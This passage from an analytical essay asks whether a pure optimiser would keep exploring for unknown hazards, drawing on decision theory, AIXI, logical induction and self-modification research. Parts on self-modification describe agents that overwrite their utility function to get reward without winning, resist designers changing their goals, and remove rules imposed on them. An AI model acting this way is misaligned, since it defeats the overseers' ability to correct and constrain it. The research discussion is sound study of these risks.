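Kunnas also concludes too quickly that a search will go unfunded if its value is incalculable. An optimiser that believes its model is complete will calculate that a search for unlisted hazards is worth exactly zero, so it does have a number, although that number may be wrong. If it suspects that its model is incomplete, zero is no longer a neutral default. Suppose, using the same figures as for the hidden defect, that a broad inspection costs 1 and has a 50 per cent chance of catching an unlisted hazard that would otherwise cost 1,000,000. Skipping the inspection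 makes sense only if the probability of such a hazard is below 2 in a million. An optimiser that skips it because it has no idea of the probability is acting as if it knew the probability was that low.

If the optimiser can't put a value on unlisted hazards, it can't put a value on its present method either, because one of those hazards could strike while it is exploiting that method. Kunnas breaks his own rule, since his paperclip example gives a search for unknown unknowns a 0.01 per cent chance of success.

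### A probability for "something else"

In 1970 the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony proposed that scientists who compare theories should include a catch-all hypothesis that none of the theories on their list is true. They can give it a probability without knowing what it contains.

Suppose the agent with the coin gives a probability of 0.49 to the coin being fair, 0.49 to it being biased to land heads four times in five, and 0.02 to "something else". If the coin then rolls down a drain, which neither of the first two hypotheses allowed for, the probability of "something else" rises to 1, even if the agent had never thought of drains.

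The usual objection is that a catch-all hypothesis predicts nothing definite. To update its probabilities after 60 heads in 100 tosses, the agent has to know how likely that result was if "something else" was going on, and it can only guess. The table shows three guesses and the probability of "something else" that results from each.

| How likely the result was under "something else" | After 60 heads in 100 | After 600 heads in 1,000 |
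|---|---|---|
| As likely as with a 60 per cent coin | 23% | over 99.9% |
| As likely as any other number of heads | 3.6% | over 99.9% |
| One chance in a million | 0.0004% | 99.9% |

After 100 tosses, the conclusion depends heavily on the guess. After 1,000, the listed hypotheses have failed so badly that all three guesses lead to the same conclusion. An agent can therefore use a catch-all to detect that its model has failed, but the catch-all is unreliable when the evidence is weaker, and it doesn't show what is wrong with the model.

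Its response to success also partly supports Kunnas, who says that good predictions make the agent doubt its model less. If the coin is fair and lands heads 500 times in 1,000, then under the second guess the probability of "something else" falls from 2 per cent to about 0.16 per cent.

But the agent should not let all its doubt shrink like this. Some unlisted possibilities, like the asteroid, lead to the same everyday observations as the model until disaster strikes, so the model's everyday success is no evidence against them. Suppose the agent splits the 2 per cent, giving 1 per cent to unlisted possibilities that would change the tosses and 1 per cent to ones that wouldn't. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the probability of the second kind has risen to 2 per cent, because the tosses have all but ruled out the four-in-five coin and the remaining possibilities share its probability. An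 optimiser that makes this distinction can become almost certain about everyday events and still doubt that it has listed all the hazards that give no warning. But it needs some basis for the initial 1 per cent, and everyday observations can't provide one.

### Learning from past surprises

An agent could base the probability on how often it has been surprised before. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method for doing this, which he credited to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind by dividing the number of one-off incidents by the total. If an optimiser has recorded 1,000 incidents in its factories, and 12 of them were of kinds seen only once, the estimate is 12/1,000, or 1.2 per cent.

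This works because, if the same 1,000 incidents had happened in a random order, the last one would have been new only if it was the only incident of its kind in the record. That is true of 12 of the 1,000. The method doesn't require a list of the kinds that might exist.

Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, accepts that nobody can give a probability to a particular thing she has never conceived of. But she can still have beliefs about whether the next thing she meets will be new, and he shows how to work out these beliefs from her choices between bets. One of the rules he studies gives the chance of something new as

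(α × K + θ) / (T + θ),

where T is the number of observations so far and K is the number of different kinds among them. A higher θ means that she expected more novelty at the start, and a higher α means that past novelties make her expect more of them. The oldest version, which the mathematician Augustus De Morgan published in 1838, has α = 0 and θ = 1. After 1,000 incidents it gives about 0.1 per cent. If the 1,000 incidents were of 40 different kinds, a version with α = 0.3 and θ = 1 gives 1.3 per cent, which is close to the Good–Turing estimate.

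In both versions, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind falls towards zero, but new kinds never stop appearing. De Morgan's rule predicts about seven more between the thousandth incident and the millionth. The other version predicts about 300, although by the millionth incident only about one in 10,000 will be of a new kind. An optimiser may therefore expect new kinds to keep appearing for ever, yet come to think they are too rare to prepare for.

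These estimates assume that new observations arise in the same way as earlier ones. A thousand incidents in factories on Earth are little help in predicting what will go wrong on Mars. An optimiser that has narrowed its activities to one method will also meet fewer new kinds of incident, and it might wrongly conclude that few are left in the world. The result also depends on how the optimiser sorts incidents. Nearly everything is new if it counts every cracked valve as a separate kind, but almost nothing is if it counts them all as "equipment failure".

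The most serious limitation is that the estimates cover only frequency, and an estimate of severity from the same record can be far too low. If the first incident of each of the 40 recorded kinds caused an average loss of 500, the optimiser might put the expected loss from new kinds at 0.012 × 500 = 6 per incident. But if one new kind in 1,000 causes a loss of 10,000,000, the true average is at least 10,000 and the expected loss is at least 120 per incident. There is a 96 per cent chance that a record of 40 kinds would include none that severe.

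The record also can't contain an incident that destroyed the optimiser. The optimiser could learn about fatal incidents only from what happened to others, which gives it an instrumental reason to study other agents and perhaps to leave some of them alone.

### Making decisions with "none of the above"

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) shows how an agent that suspects its list of possibilities is incomplete could still maximise expected utility. The paper adds an extra consequence, "none of the above", to those the agent can describe. It proves that if the agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, the agent's choices reveal both a probability and a utility for the extra consequence.

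In their example, a patient chooses between an old medicine, which people have taken for years without side effects, and a new one that seems more effective but might have long-term effects that nobody has imagined. Suppose the old medicine works 60 per cent of the time. The new one works 75 per cent of the time, fails 20 per cent of the time and leads to "none of the above" 5 per cent of the time. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the old medicine has an expected utility of 0.6 and the new one has 0.75 + 0.05u, where u is the utility she assigns to the unknown consequence. She should take the new medicine unless u is below −3.

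According to Karni and Vierø, u expresses the agent's attitude to the unknown, which may be fear or excitement. Their theory gives no way to determine which attitude is justified or to choose the 5 per cent. An optimiser can therefore include unknown consequences in its calculations without contradicting itself, but the calculations could still be badly wrong. Karni and Vierø also leave the discovery of new actions for later work. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the approach to decisions over long periods.

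When the agent does discover something new, it has to make room for it among its old probabilities. In 2013 Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for this called reverse Bayesianism, which *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) sets out as

P₁(E) / P₁(F) = P₀(E) / P₀(F),

where E and F are events the agent already knew about, and P₀ and P₁ are its probabilities before and after the discovery. If the agent thought heads and tails equally likely and then gives the drain a probability of 0.02, heads and tails get 0.49 each.

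This is sensible for the drain, which has no bearing on whether heads is more likely than tails. But *Unforeseen Evidence* notes that becoming aware of something can itself be informative. Holliday's investor, for example, should think his firm less likely to be profitable once he hears of a type of fraud that none of his checks could have detected, so the ratio of his probabilities for "profitable" and "unprofitable" has to change.

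Kunnas assumes that learning reduces an agent's uncertainty. In Karni and Vierø's theory, a discovery can make the agent's sense of its own ignorance shrink, grow or stay the same. Each time explorers mapped an unknown region of the Earth, there were fewer left to map, whereas discovering the structure of DNA answered some questions in biology but showed scientists how much else they didn't know. An optimiser that made discoveries like that of DNA's structure would have more reason to search for unlisted possibilities as its model improved.

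Schipper also describes Simon Grant and John Quiggin's 2013 argument that an agent which has repeatedly become aware of new things should infer that there are probably more. This is ordinary induction, so an optimiser with a fixed goal could use it. An optimiser that remembered being surprised 40 times and still believed it was aware of everything would be ignoring evidence.

Quiggin has also defined a value of awareness, by analogy with the value of information. The optimiser with the underground pipe shows how the two differ. If it had never thought of leaks, it would never dig. Hearing about them would therefore save it almost 1,000 per period in the long run, but only someone who already knows about leaks can calculate this. The optimiser would have to estimate the value from what its earlier discoveries were worth, which raises the problem of severity again.

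### Whether a search would find anything

Even if an optimiser decides to search, it may never find what it is missing. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, studied an agent that can take only the actions it is aware of, plus a special action called "explore", which may reveal a new one. The probability that it does can depend on how many times the agent has already tried. Each failure to find the power button on a new phone makes the next try more likely to succeed, because there are fewer places left to look, whereas each failure to find a mathematical proof may make success seem less likely, because there may be no proof.

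In their first example, the agent knows a great deal. It knows that there is exactly one undiscovered action and what it pays, but not what the action is. If it hasn't succeeded yet, its first search has a 1 in 4 chance of success, its second 1 in 9, its third 1 in 16 and so on. The chance that it is still searching after t attempts is

(t + 2) / (2(t + 1)),

which is always more than one half. If the known action pays 1 per period and the undiscovered one pays 3, no strategy can have an expected payoff above 2 per period, however long the agent searches.

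If the chances are instead 1 in 2, 1 in 3, 1 in 4 and so on, the probability that the agent is still searching after t attempts is 1/(t + 1). This is 1 per cent after 99 attempts and approaches zero as the attempts continue. Each search is less likely to succeed than the last in both cases, but the chances add up to only about 0.64 in the first case, whereas their sum grows without limit in the second.

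Halpern and colleagues prove that if the chances of discovery have a finite sum and no search is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee a reward close to the best possible. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm, URMAX, gets as close as its user likes, with as high a probability as they like. It works even if the number of undiscovered actions and the reward from the best one are unknown.

This result is no reason to prefer an agent that values exploration for its own sake. When the sum is finite, such an agent could search for ever and still have more than an even chance of never finding the action. When the sum is infinite, a pure optimiser that searched often enough would succeed just as well.

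URMAX doesn't search for ever either. It treats a situation as fully searched once the chances of discovery for the attempts so far add up to a target, which is higher if the user will accept less risk of missing something. Suppose there is only one situation and each search has a 1 in 100 chance of finding something if there is anything to find. The algorithm then searches about 600 times for a risk setting of 1 per cent and about 1,060 times for 0.01 per cent. If the chance instead falls with each search, from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3 and so on, the 1 per cent setting still requires only about 610 searches, but the 0.01 per cent setting requires about 61,000.

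Halpern and colleagues give the agent subjective probabilities of discovery at the start, and Kunnas could object that the optimiser has none. They also measure success by the payoff the agent eventually reaches, so a discounting optimiser might stop searching much earlier than URMAX, just as the shop owner gave up on a good price. Their "explore" action can't do permanent harm, whereas a search for unlisted hazards might set one off. The theorem therefore shows when searching can work, but not that a pure optimiser would choose to search enough.

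### When any number would be arbitrary

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. A casino faces risk, while someone founding the first company in a new industry faces what economists now call Knightian uncertainty. If unknown unknowns are a case of Knightian uncertainty, an optimiser could still make up a probability for them, but it would have no good reason to choose that one over another a thousand times larger.

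Anthony DiGiovanni has developed this objection in a series of essays about altruists who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that they should use a set of probability distributions instead of one, and consider one strategy better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If neither strategy does, the two can't be compared.

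Suppose the optimiser can only narrow the probability of an unlisted hazard to between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 100. As before, an inspection reduces utility by 1 and catches half of these hazards, and a hazard it misses reduces utility by 1,000,000.

| | Expected loss if the hazard is least likely | Expected loss if the hazard is most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 1.00005 | 5,001 |
| Don't inspect | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

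Neither option is better in both columns, so DiGiovanni's rule gives the optimiser no reason to inspect and no reason not to. For Kunnas to be right, the optimiser must decide against exploring in every such case, and that requires a further rule. An optimiser that chose the option with the smaller worst-case loss would inspect. One that stuck with what it was already doing whenever it couldn't compare two options would keep inspecting if it had been inspecting before.

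DiGiovanni also rejects the idea that the consequences people haven't thought of cancel out and can be ignored. Discovering a new consequence should change what someone expects of those still undiscovered, and there is no reason for these changes to balance exactly. His view therefore conflicts with valuing the search at zero, though he agrees with Kunnas that nobody can calculate its value.

The table assumes that inspecting is safe. DiGiovanni's main worry is that actions can backfire in ways nobody has thought of. For example, he suggests that research into controlling AI systems that might turn against people could lower the chance of AI permanently taking power from humans by up to 2 percentage points, or raise it by up to 1 by making AI companies complacent. He says he made the numbers up, and his point is that nobody has grounds for a narrower range. If an inspection could similarly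 cause the disaster it is meant to prevent, even an optimiser that considered only the worst case might not inspect.

He also doubts that people can learn much about undiscovered possibilities from the ones they have discovered, because the discoveries aren't a random sample. People tend to think of possibilities that interest them or support what they already want to do. An optimiser might have a similar bias if it discovered most of its hazards where it had installed sensors, which would make the severity estimate even less reliable.

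But DiGiovanni accepts that some small-scale decisions can rest on intuitive judgements, despite unawareness, if the people making them understand the mechanisms well and have a good record in similar situations. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) answers the objection that unawareness affects everyday choices too by saying that two actions become incomparable only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. So an optimiser that runs one factory may have a reasonable basis for its inspection budget. DiGiovanni extends his argument to any very far-reaching system of values, so an optimiser that spreads through the galaxy may lack such a basis.

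Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers whom DiGiovanni discusses, see no fundamental difference between unawareness and ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases people lack information and still have to weigh the possibilities. DiGiovanni replies that people can weigh only the possibilities they can specify, and that any exact utility for the catch-all would be arbitrary. This is a strong objection to calling such a number well founded. But a pure optimiser by definition assigns one probability to each possibility, and an arbitrary probability can lead it to inspect just as a justified one can. If the probability is too high, the optimiser will waste resources on inspections, and if it is too low, the optimiser will be exposed to unknown unknowns.

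Another critic, in *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, accepts imprecise probabilities but doubts that they leave people with no reason even to learn. The essay points out that having no reason to learn would conflict with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek certain useful things, such as knowledge. DiGiovanni said in an online discussion, *AMA* (2026), that people are clueless mostly because they haven't yet developed the relevant theory. If so, research could reduce their cluelessness, although by his rule it would also have to beat the alternatives under every distribution in the set.

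### An agent that considers every computable world

AIXI seems to avoid the problem because its prior covers every computable world, so anything computable is at worst a known unknown. If the world is computable, AIXI is a counterexample to Kunnas's claim that even an agent with unlimited computing power couldn't give meaningful probabilities to concepts it hasn't invented. For example, a computer can simulate quantum mechanics, although very slowly, so AIXI's prior includes quantum worlds before it has made any observations, and it doesn't need to invent the concept.

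But a program on the list can still have very little weight. Suppose the shortest program for a quantum world is 1,000 bits longer than the shortest one for a Newtonian world, and each extra bit halves the prior probability. AIXI then starts with odds of about 10^301 to 1 against the quantum program. The odds would become about even after 1,000 yes-or-no observations that the quantum program predicted correctly and the Newtonian one gave a 50% chance. Before any such observations, though, the chance of confirming that particular program would add almost nothing to the value of an experiment. The experiment might still be worthwhile, because many other programs could predict a useful surprise from it. Otherwise AIXI would calculate that exploring outside its current theory has too little value, and Kunnas could be right about the result despite being wrong about the calculation.

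AIXI's list of environments may also leave out a world that contains a copy of AIXI, because no computer program can do everything AIXI does.

Any optimiser that people could build would have a much larger gap, because it could check only a limited number of programs. It might know how much prior probability it had left out. For example, if all the programs of length n have a total prior probability of 2^(−n), an optimiser that has checked every program up to 20 bits long has left out about one part in a million. But after it makes observations, the right probability for the unchecked programs depends on how well they would have predicted those observations, and the optimiser can't find that out without running them.

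## Whether an optimiser would bind itself to keep exploring

An optimiser that can't measure what its model leaves out might still foresee that it will one day stop exploring. While it still doubts its model, it could bind itself to keep exploring after those doubts have gone. Kunnas argues that a pure optimiser would never do this.

### Kunnas's self-modification argument

In *The Brittle Superintelligence*, an optimiser whose goal is to maximise paperclips considers changing that goal to include keeping a 10 per cent exploration budget. The budget would lower its paperclip production by 0.1 per cent. The optimiser refuses because it has to judge the change by its current goal, and the change would mean fewer paperclips.

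The example includes the output lost to the budget but not the budget's possible benefits. A budget that lowers output by 0.1 per cent is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing everything by more than about 1 in 1,000, or if it leads to a method that is more than 0.1 per cent better. Kunnas may mean that 0.1 per cent is the loss after counting such benefits, and the figure does look low for a budget that takes a tenth of the optimiser's resources. But then the example shows only that the optimiser won't adopt a budget it already expects to be a net loss.

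The optimiser doesn't need to bind itself to explore when exploring increases its paperclip output, because it will choose to do that anyway. Binding changes what it does only if it forces the later optimiser to explore when it otherwise wouldn't.

An agent can also bind its actions without changing its goal. Someone who sets up a monthly payment into a pension hasn't started to value the payments for their own sake. The optimiser could build a tenth of its machines so that they can only run experiments, and still care only about paperclips. If it had a good reason to do this, it would meet Kunnas's condition for refutation, which is permanent exploration by an agent that doesn't value exploration as an end.

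### What a self-modifying agent would change

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that, at each step, acts on the world and also chooses either its policy or its utility function for the next step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, so an agent can learn from experience throughout its life without changing its policy. Whether and how the agent modifies itself depends on how it evaluates the future.

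| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later actions to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have by then | Its present policy | Adopts a goal that gives every outcome the top score |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | Doesn't care whether it modifies itself, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will have by then | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present goal |

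Their example is a program that is rewarded for winning at chess. It finds a bug in the text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic version does this and then gets its reward without winning. The realistic version predicts that its later self would play badly, and it still scores that future by games won, so it does not replace its utility function.

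Kunnas's perfect maximiser is what Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent. They prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original goal. This mostly supports Kunnas, because the optimiser won't take on a goal that makes it explore more than it thinks is good for paperclips. But he overstates the case when he calls it incapable of changing its goal. If the optimiser with the underground pipe was going to dig every 14 periods anyway, it could add "dig every 14 periods" to its goal without losing or gaining anything.

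Designers could add random exploration or Thompson sampling to prevent lock-in like AIXI's. But Everitt and colleagues note that these methods usually lower expected utility by the agent's own estimate, so a realistic agent might rewrite itself to stop exploring. It would also resist designers who tried to change its goal later.

### Why an optimiser would rather decide later

A pure optimiser has a better reason not to bind itself than the one Kunnas gives. If it keeps the same goal and updates its beliefs correctly, it will know more later, so it should expect its later choices to be at least as good as any rule it could fix today.

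Suppose an optimiser thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its environment is stable and a 20 per cent chance that it is changing. A permanent exploration budget would lower its output by 0.1 per cent in a stable environment and raise it by 2 per cent in a changing one. In a year, the optimiser will find out which environment it is in.

| Plan | Stable environment | Changing environment | Expected change in output |
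|---|---|---|---|
| Never explore | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bind itself now to explore | −0.1% | +2% | +0.32% |
| Decide in a year | 0 | +2% | +0.40% |

Binding is better than never exploring, so Kunnas's example fails here. Waiting a year to decide is better still, which follows from applying Good's theorem to the optimiser's own future. If the optimiser learned nothing during the year, it would choose to explore and get the same 0.32 per cent as if it had bound itself. For simplicity, the table ignores the first year's output.

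Foreseeing lock-in doesn't by itself give an optimiser a reason to bind itself to keep exploring. Even if the shop owner works out on her first day that she may abandon a good price for ever, she won't commit to trying it for longer, because that would lower her expected total. Likewise, the optimiser that stops after 16 clean tests would have calculated at the start that a seventeenth wasn't worth running.

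### When binding is worthwhile

The argument for waiting assumes that the optimiser will judge correctly in a year's time. Suppose instead that it will be overconfident, and will conclude that its environment is stable in a fraction e of the cases where it is changing. Waiting is then worth 0.40 × (1 − e) per cent, and binding is better if e is more than 0.2.

Even this isn't quite enough, because the later optimiser might remember how often it makes this mistake. If e is more than 0.2, then whenever it concludes that its environment is stable, there is more than a 4.8 per cent chance that it is wrong. Exploring is then worthwhile, since it gains 2 per cent if the environment is changing and loses only 0.1 per cent if it isn't. A later optimiser that accounted for its error rate would therefore explore without any rule. Binding helps only if the optimiser expects to make the mistake and to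 forget or ignore how often it does so.

An agent that updates its beliefs correctly can't expect to become overconfident. If it gives an unlisted hazard a 2 per cent chance today, the average of the probabilities it might give next year, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, must also be 2 per cent. It may think the figure will probably fall close to zero, but only if it also thinks there is a small chance of a large rise. To predict overconfidence, it has to doubt its own updating. It could have good evidence for that doubt, such as a record of trusting earlier models too much.

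This leaves Kunnas with a dilemma. A perfect maximiser refuses to bind itself because it expects its later judgement to be good. An optimiser heading for the overconfidence he describes isn't perfect. If it realises this in time, binding itself could increase its expected paperclips. If it doesn't, it will fail to bind itself because it doesn't know its own faults, not because its goal forbids it.

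An agent might also bind itself because it discounts inconsistently. Suppose it counts everything after today at half its value, and a test planned for Friday loses it 1 on the day and gains it 1.5 the week after. On Monday, both amounts are in the future, so the test looks worth 0.5 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.25. On Friday, the loss counts in full and the gain is halved, so the test looks worth 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 and the agent skips it. On Monday, the agent therefore has a reason to commit itself to the test. An agent with a fixed discount factor never changes its mind in this way, because moving from Monday to Friday scales the loss and the gain equally. Inconsistent discounting gives many people a reason to bind themselves, but the optimisers in this debate discount consistently and so don't have this reason.

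A fixed rule could also help an optimiser with limited computation, which might do better by following a simple schedule than by recalculating the value of every test and sometimes getting it wrong. But an agent that makes mistakes can also choose a bad rule. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show that the reassuring result for perfectly rational agents fails for imperfect ones. They consider agents that sometimes choose the wrong action, have goals that don't quite match human values, have inaccurate models or discount the future wrongly. Self-modification can make such an agent's performance deteriorate exponentially. For example, if each change reduced its performance by 1 per cent, it would have about 37 per cent left after 100 changes.

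### Binding to influence others

An optimiser can also benefit from binding its later self when that self would make no mistake, if other agents respond to what they expect it to do. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that will learn a bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then take either 5 or 10. When the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward if a powerful predictor thinks it would have taken 5 had the bit been 0.

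Suppose the reward is 100. An agent that commits in advance to taking 5 when the bit is 0 can expect 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 5 = 57.5. Without a commitment, it will take 10 whatever the bit is, because once it knows that the bit is 0, taking 5 instead of 10 only loses it 5. The predictor foresees this, so the agent gets only 10.

Similarly, a supplier might check its parts carefully only because it expects the optimiser to inspect them. When the parts arrive, the optimiser is confident they are sound, so inspecting them seems wasteful. But if the supplier knew the optimiser would skip the inspection for this reason, it would stop being careful. The optimiser may therefore want to bind itself to inspect. Binding itself would not help the optimiser in Kunnas's story for long, because that optimiser turns its suppliers into raw material.

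### Making the binding hold

The later optimiser may also try to remove the rule that its earlier self adopted to keep it exploring. If it believes that exploring is useless, it will expect removing the rule to save 0.1 per cent of its output in every period. That saving is worth a tenth of one period's output today if the discount factor is 0.99, and ten periods' output if it is 0.9999. The rule will last only if removing it would use up more output than that, so a more patient optimiser needs a rule that is harder to remove.

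Kunnas recommends that designers separate an AI system's constraints from the part that optimises, so that the optimising part can't remove them. This is sensible, but it conflicts with his claim that exploration lasts only if the agent values it as an end. A pure optimiser would also keep exploring if a constraint it couldn't remove required it to.

### Agents that force themselves to explore

Some researchers have designed agents with a built-in rule of this kind. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language such as arithmetic and refines these probabilities over time. The statements include claims about the results of long computations and about the algorithm's own probabilities, so the algorithm is well suited to an agent that has to reason about its own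 program. The probabilities work like prices in a market where simple programs, called traders, bet on which statements are true.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why an agent that uses these probabilities may need to explore. Suppose that in every round the agent can take 5 or 10 and wants the larger number. It estimates what it would get if it took each one. A rich trader could bet that taking 10 would yield nothing. The agent then takes 5, and the bet is cancelled because the agent didn't take 10. The trader loses no money and can make the same bet in the next round, so the agent can keep taking 5 forever.

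The usual remedy is to make the agent take each action with some small probability, whatever it believes. The trader then loses money whenever the agent takes 10, and the agent learns to take 10 in nearly every round.

A few trials may not be enough for a good estimate, though. The LessWrong post *Musings on Exploration* (2018) points out that estimates are less reliable for actions the agent rarely takes, because calculating them involves dividing by the action's probability. An error of 0.001 before the division becomes 0.1 if the agent takes the action 1 per cent of the time, and 10 if it takes it 0.01 per cent of the time.

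Unlike a pure optimiser, these agents score each round separately, so they don't count what a trial now might be worth in later rounds. A pure optimiser counts that value, so it needs no separate rule to make it try the 10, as long as it sees a reasonable chance that the 10 is better.

Forced exploration can also teach the agent to act in a way that gets it less reward. Suppose the agent can take 5 or 10, and gets a much larger reward if its logical inductor predicts that it will take 5. The inductor can't tell in advance when the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same whichever number the agent takes in an exploring round. Taking 10 therefore always looks better, and the agent comes to take 10 nearly every time. The inductor learns to predict this, so the agent misses the larger reward.

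### The Troll Bridge problem

The Troll Bridge problem penalises exploration. In the version that *Musings on Exploration* describes, an agent gets 1 for crossing a bridge safely and 0.5 for not crossing. If the agent crosses because of its exploration rule, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that starts out too pessimistic about crossing will cross only when the rule forces it to, so the bridge will blow up every time it crosses. It learns never to cross by choice, although that would have been safe.

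Demski, in *Troll Bridge*, credits the main results to Sam Eisenstat and gives a more troubling version, in which an agent can refuse to cross even after a long record of safe crossings. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion is worth −10 and not crossing is worth 0. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring or because its logic is inconsistent. The agent can reason about its own program as follows:

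1. Suppose I can prove that crossing is worth −10.
2. I can also prove that not crossing is worth 0, so I would never choose to cross.
3. If I cross anyway, I must be exploring or my logic must be inconsistent.
4. In either case the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing really is worth −10.

The agent has shown that if it can prove that crossing is bad, then crossing is bad. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if I can prove this claim, it is true" can also prove the claim itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing is bad and does not cross. *Troll Bridge* reports that an agent using a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time and then stop crossing when it discovers this proof, though the post omits the details.

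An ordinary reinforcement learning program doesn't reason about proofs, so if it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, it will keep crossing. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) describes other ways to avoid the problem. An agent could loosen the link between proof and belief, or work out what crossing would cause instead of treating its own decision to cross as evidence.

The problem isn't a good argument against forced exploration in particular. *Musings on Exploration* calls it unfair, because someone could design a similar troll for almost any agent that explores. For example, a troll that blew up the bridge whenever the value of the information from crossing exceeded some threshold would punish a pure optimiser for exploring as a means to its goal. Experiments work because an action has the same effect whether or not someone takes it as an experiment, but the troll makes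 the effect of crossing depend on why the agent crosses.

### Whether an agent would keep the rule

*Musings on Exploration* raises a different objection, that as an agent matured it would probably remove any rule forcing it to explore. It would have a strong reason to do so, because exploring at random might lead it to launch a nuclear arsenal or overwrite its own code with random bits. The post concludes that an agent should explore only when it expects to use what it learns, and that early on it should defer to a human when it suspects an action might do permanent harm.

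In the comments, one reader doubts that the rule would disappear, arguing that an agent would keep it if it could recognise that the rule was useful. The reader frames this as whether exploration "tiles". Yudkowsky's *Tiling agents theory* uses the term for self-modifying agents that build successors very similar to themselves, like repeated tiles on a floor.

The agent may not be able to recognise that the rule is useful. Suppose the agent choosing between 5 and 10 wrongly believes that taking 10 yields nothing, and the rule makes it take 10 in one round out of 100. The agent estimates that the rule loses it 5 in each of those rounds, or 0.05 per round on average. Once it has learned that taking 10 yields 10, it does so by choice, and the rule makes it take 5 in one round out of 100, which again loses it 0.05 per round on average. The agent therefore estimates the same loss whether the rule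 is about to correct a large mistake or the agent has nothing left to learn from it.

An agent that counted later rounds could tell the two cases apart, but only if it had some doubt about its estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would try the option that yields 10 once without being forced, provided it saw more than about a 1 per cent chance of getting 10. If it thought the chance was lower, it would remove the rule that forces exploration, even though its estimate was wrong. So the agents best able to see the benefit of forced exploration mostly don't need it.

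The reader's stronger example is the "chicken rule", which some agents that choose by proving things use in place of random exploration. If such an agent proves that it won't take an action, it immediately takes it. Without this rule, the agent might prove that it won't take the 10, and could then prove anything about what would happen if it did, because anything follows from a false assumption. With the rule, an agent whose logic is consistent never finds such a proof, so the rule is never triggered. Even a pure optimiser therefore has a reason to keep the rule, since removing it would gain the agent nothing and would damage its ability to compare its options. Random exploration has a similar purpose, but it sometimes makes the agent take an action it considers worse, so the agent still has something to gain by removing it.

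## What happens when exploration is valued for its own sake

An agent that values exploration for its own sake has no reason to remove a rule that makes it explore, so Kunnas proposes building in that value from the start. But "exploration" could mean gaining information, encountering surprises or just spending time on experiments, and an agent's behaviour depends heavily on which of these its designers reward.

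### Rewarding information

Laurent Orseau, who disproved Hutter's conjecture about AIXI, has also designed agents whose only goal is knowledge. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that these agents don't have to balance exploring against exploiting, so they can concentrate entirely on exploring. A version that Orseau and colleagues introduced in 2013 maximises information gain, which measures how far an observation shifts the agent's probabilities:

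information gain = Σ P(h after) × ln [P(h after) / P(h before)], summed over all hypotheses h.

Suppose the agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads 80 per cent of the time. If the coin lands heads, the probability that it is biased rises to about 0.62, an information gain of 0.027 nats. If it lands tails, that probability falls to about 0.29, a gain of 0.095 nats. The agent gives heads a 65 per cent chance, so its expected gain from the toss is about 0.051 nats.

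Now suppose that every rate of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. After many tosses, the expected gain from one more is roughly half the ratio of the variance of the agent's estimate to the variance of a single toss. If the true rate is p, a toss has a variance of p(1 − p), and after n tosses the estimate has a variance of about p(1 − p)/n. The p(1 − p) cancels, so the expected gain is about 1/(2n).

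| Tosses so far, half of them heads | Expected gain from the next toss | 1/(2n) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | – |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.0049 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

So this motive also fades as the model improves. If an agent values one unit of information as much as 1,000 paperclips, and each toss uses up one paperclip, it will stop after about 500 tosses. Doubling the value it places on information only doubles the number of tosses. The motive fades more slowly than it did for the optimiser testing for a hidden defect, where each clean test halved the value of the next, but Kunnas's third premise still holds.

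An agent that values information for its own sake can keep exploring by moving on to something new. The first toss of each new coin is worth 0.193, however many coins the agent has already studied. But like a pure optimiser, it calculates expected gains from its own model, so it assigns no value to an experiment whose only interesting result is one it has never conceived of.

Valuing information for its own sake helps with one kind of lock-in. In the world with two buttons, AIXI assigns a 20 per cent probability to 29 presses of "down" unlocking a better reward, but it presses "up" forever because trying would sacrifice too much reward. An agent that values only information loses nothing by trying, and its expected information gain is about 0.5.

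The drawback is that information gain ignores what the information is about. Suppose an inspection is certain to reveal whether a factory has a defect, and the agent thinks the chance of one is 1 in 10,000. The expected information gain is about 0.001, which is less than the agent would get from one more toss of a coin it had already tossed 400 times. The gain is the same whether the defect would waste one paperclip or destroy the factory. A pure optimiser that would lose 1,000,000 paperclips to the defect values the inspection at 100 paperclips and places no value on the coin toss.

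### Schmidhuber's curiosity

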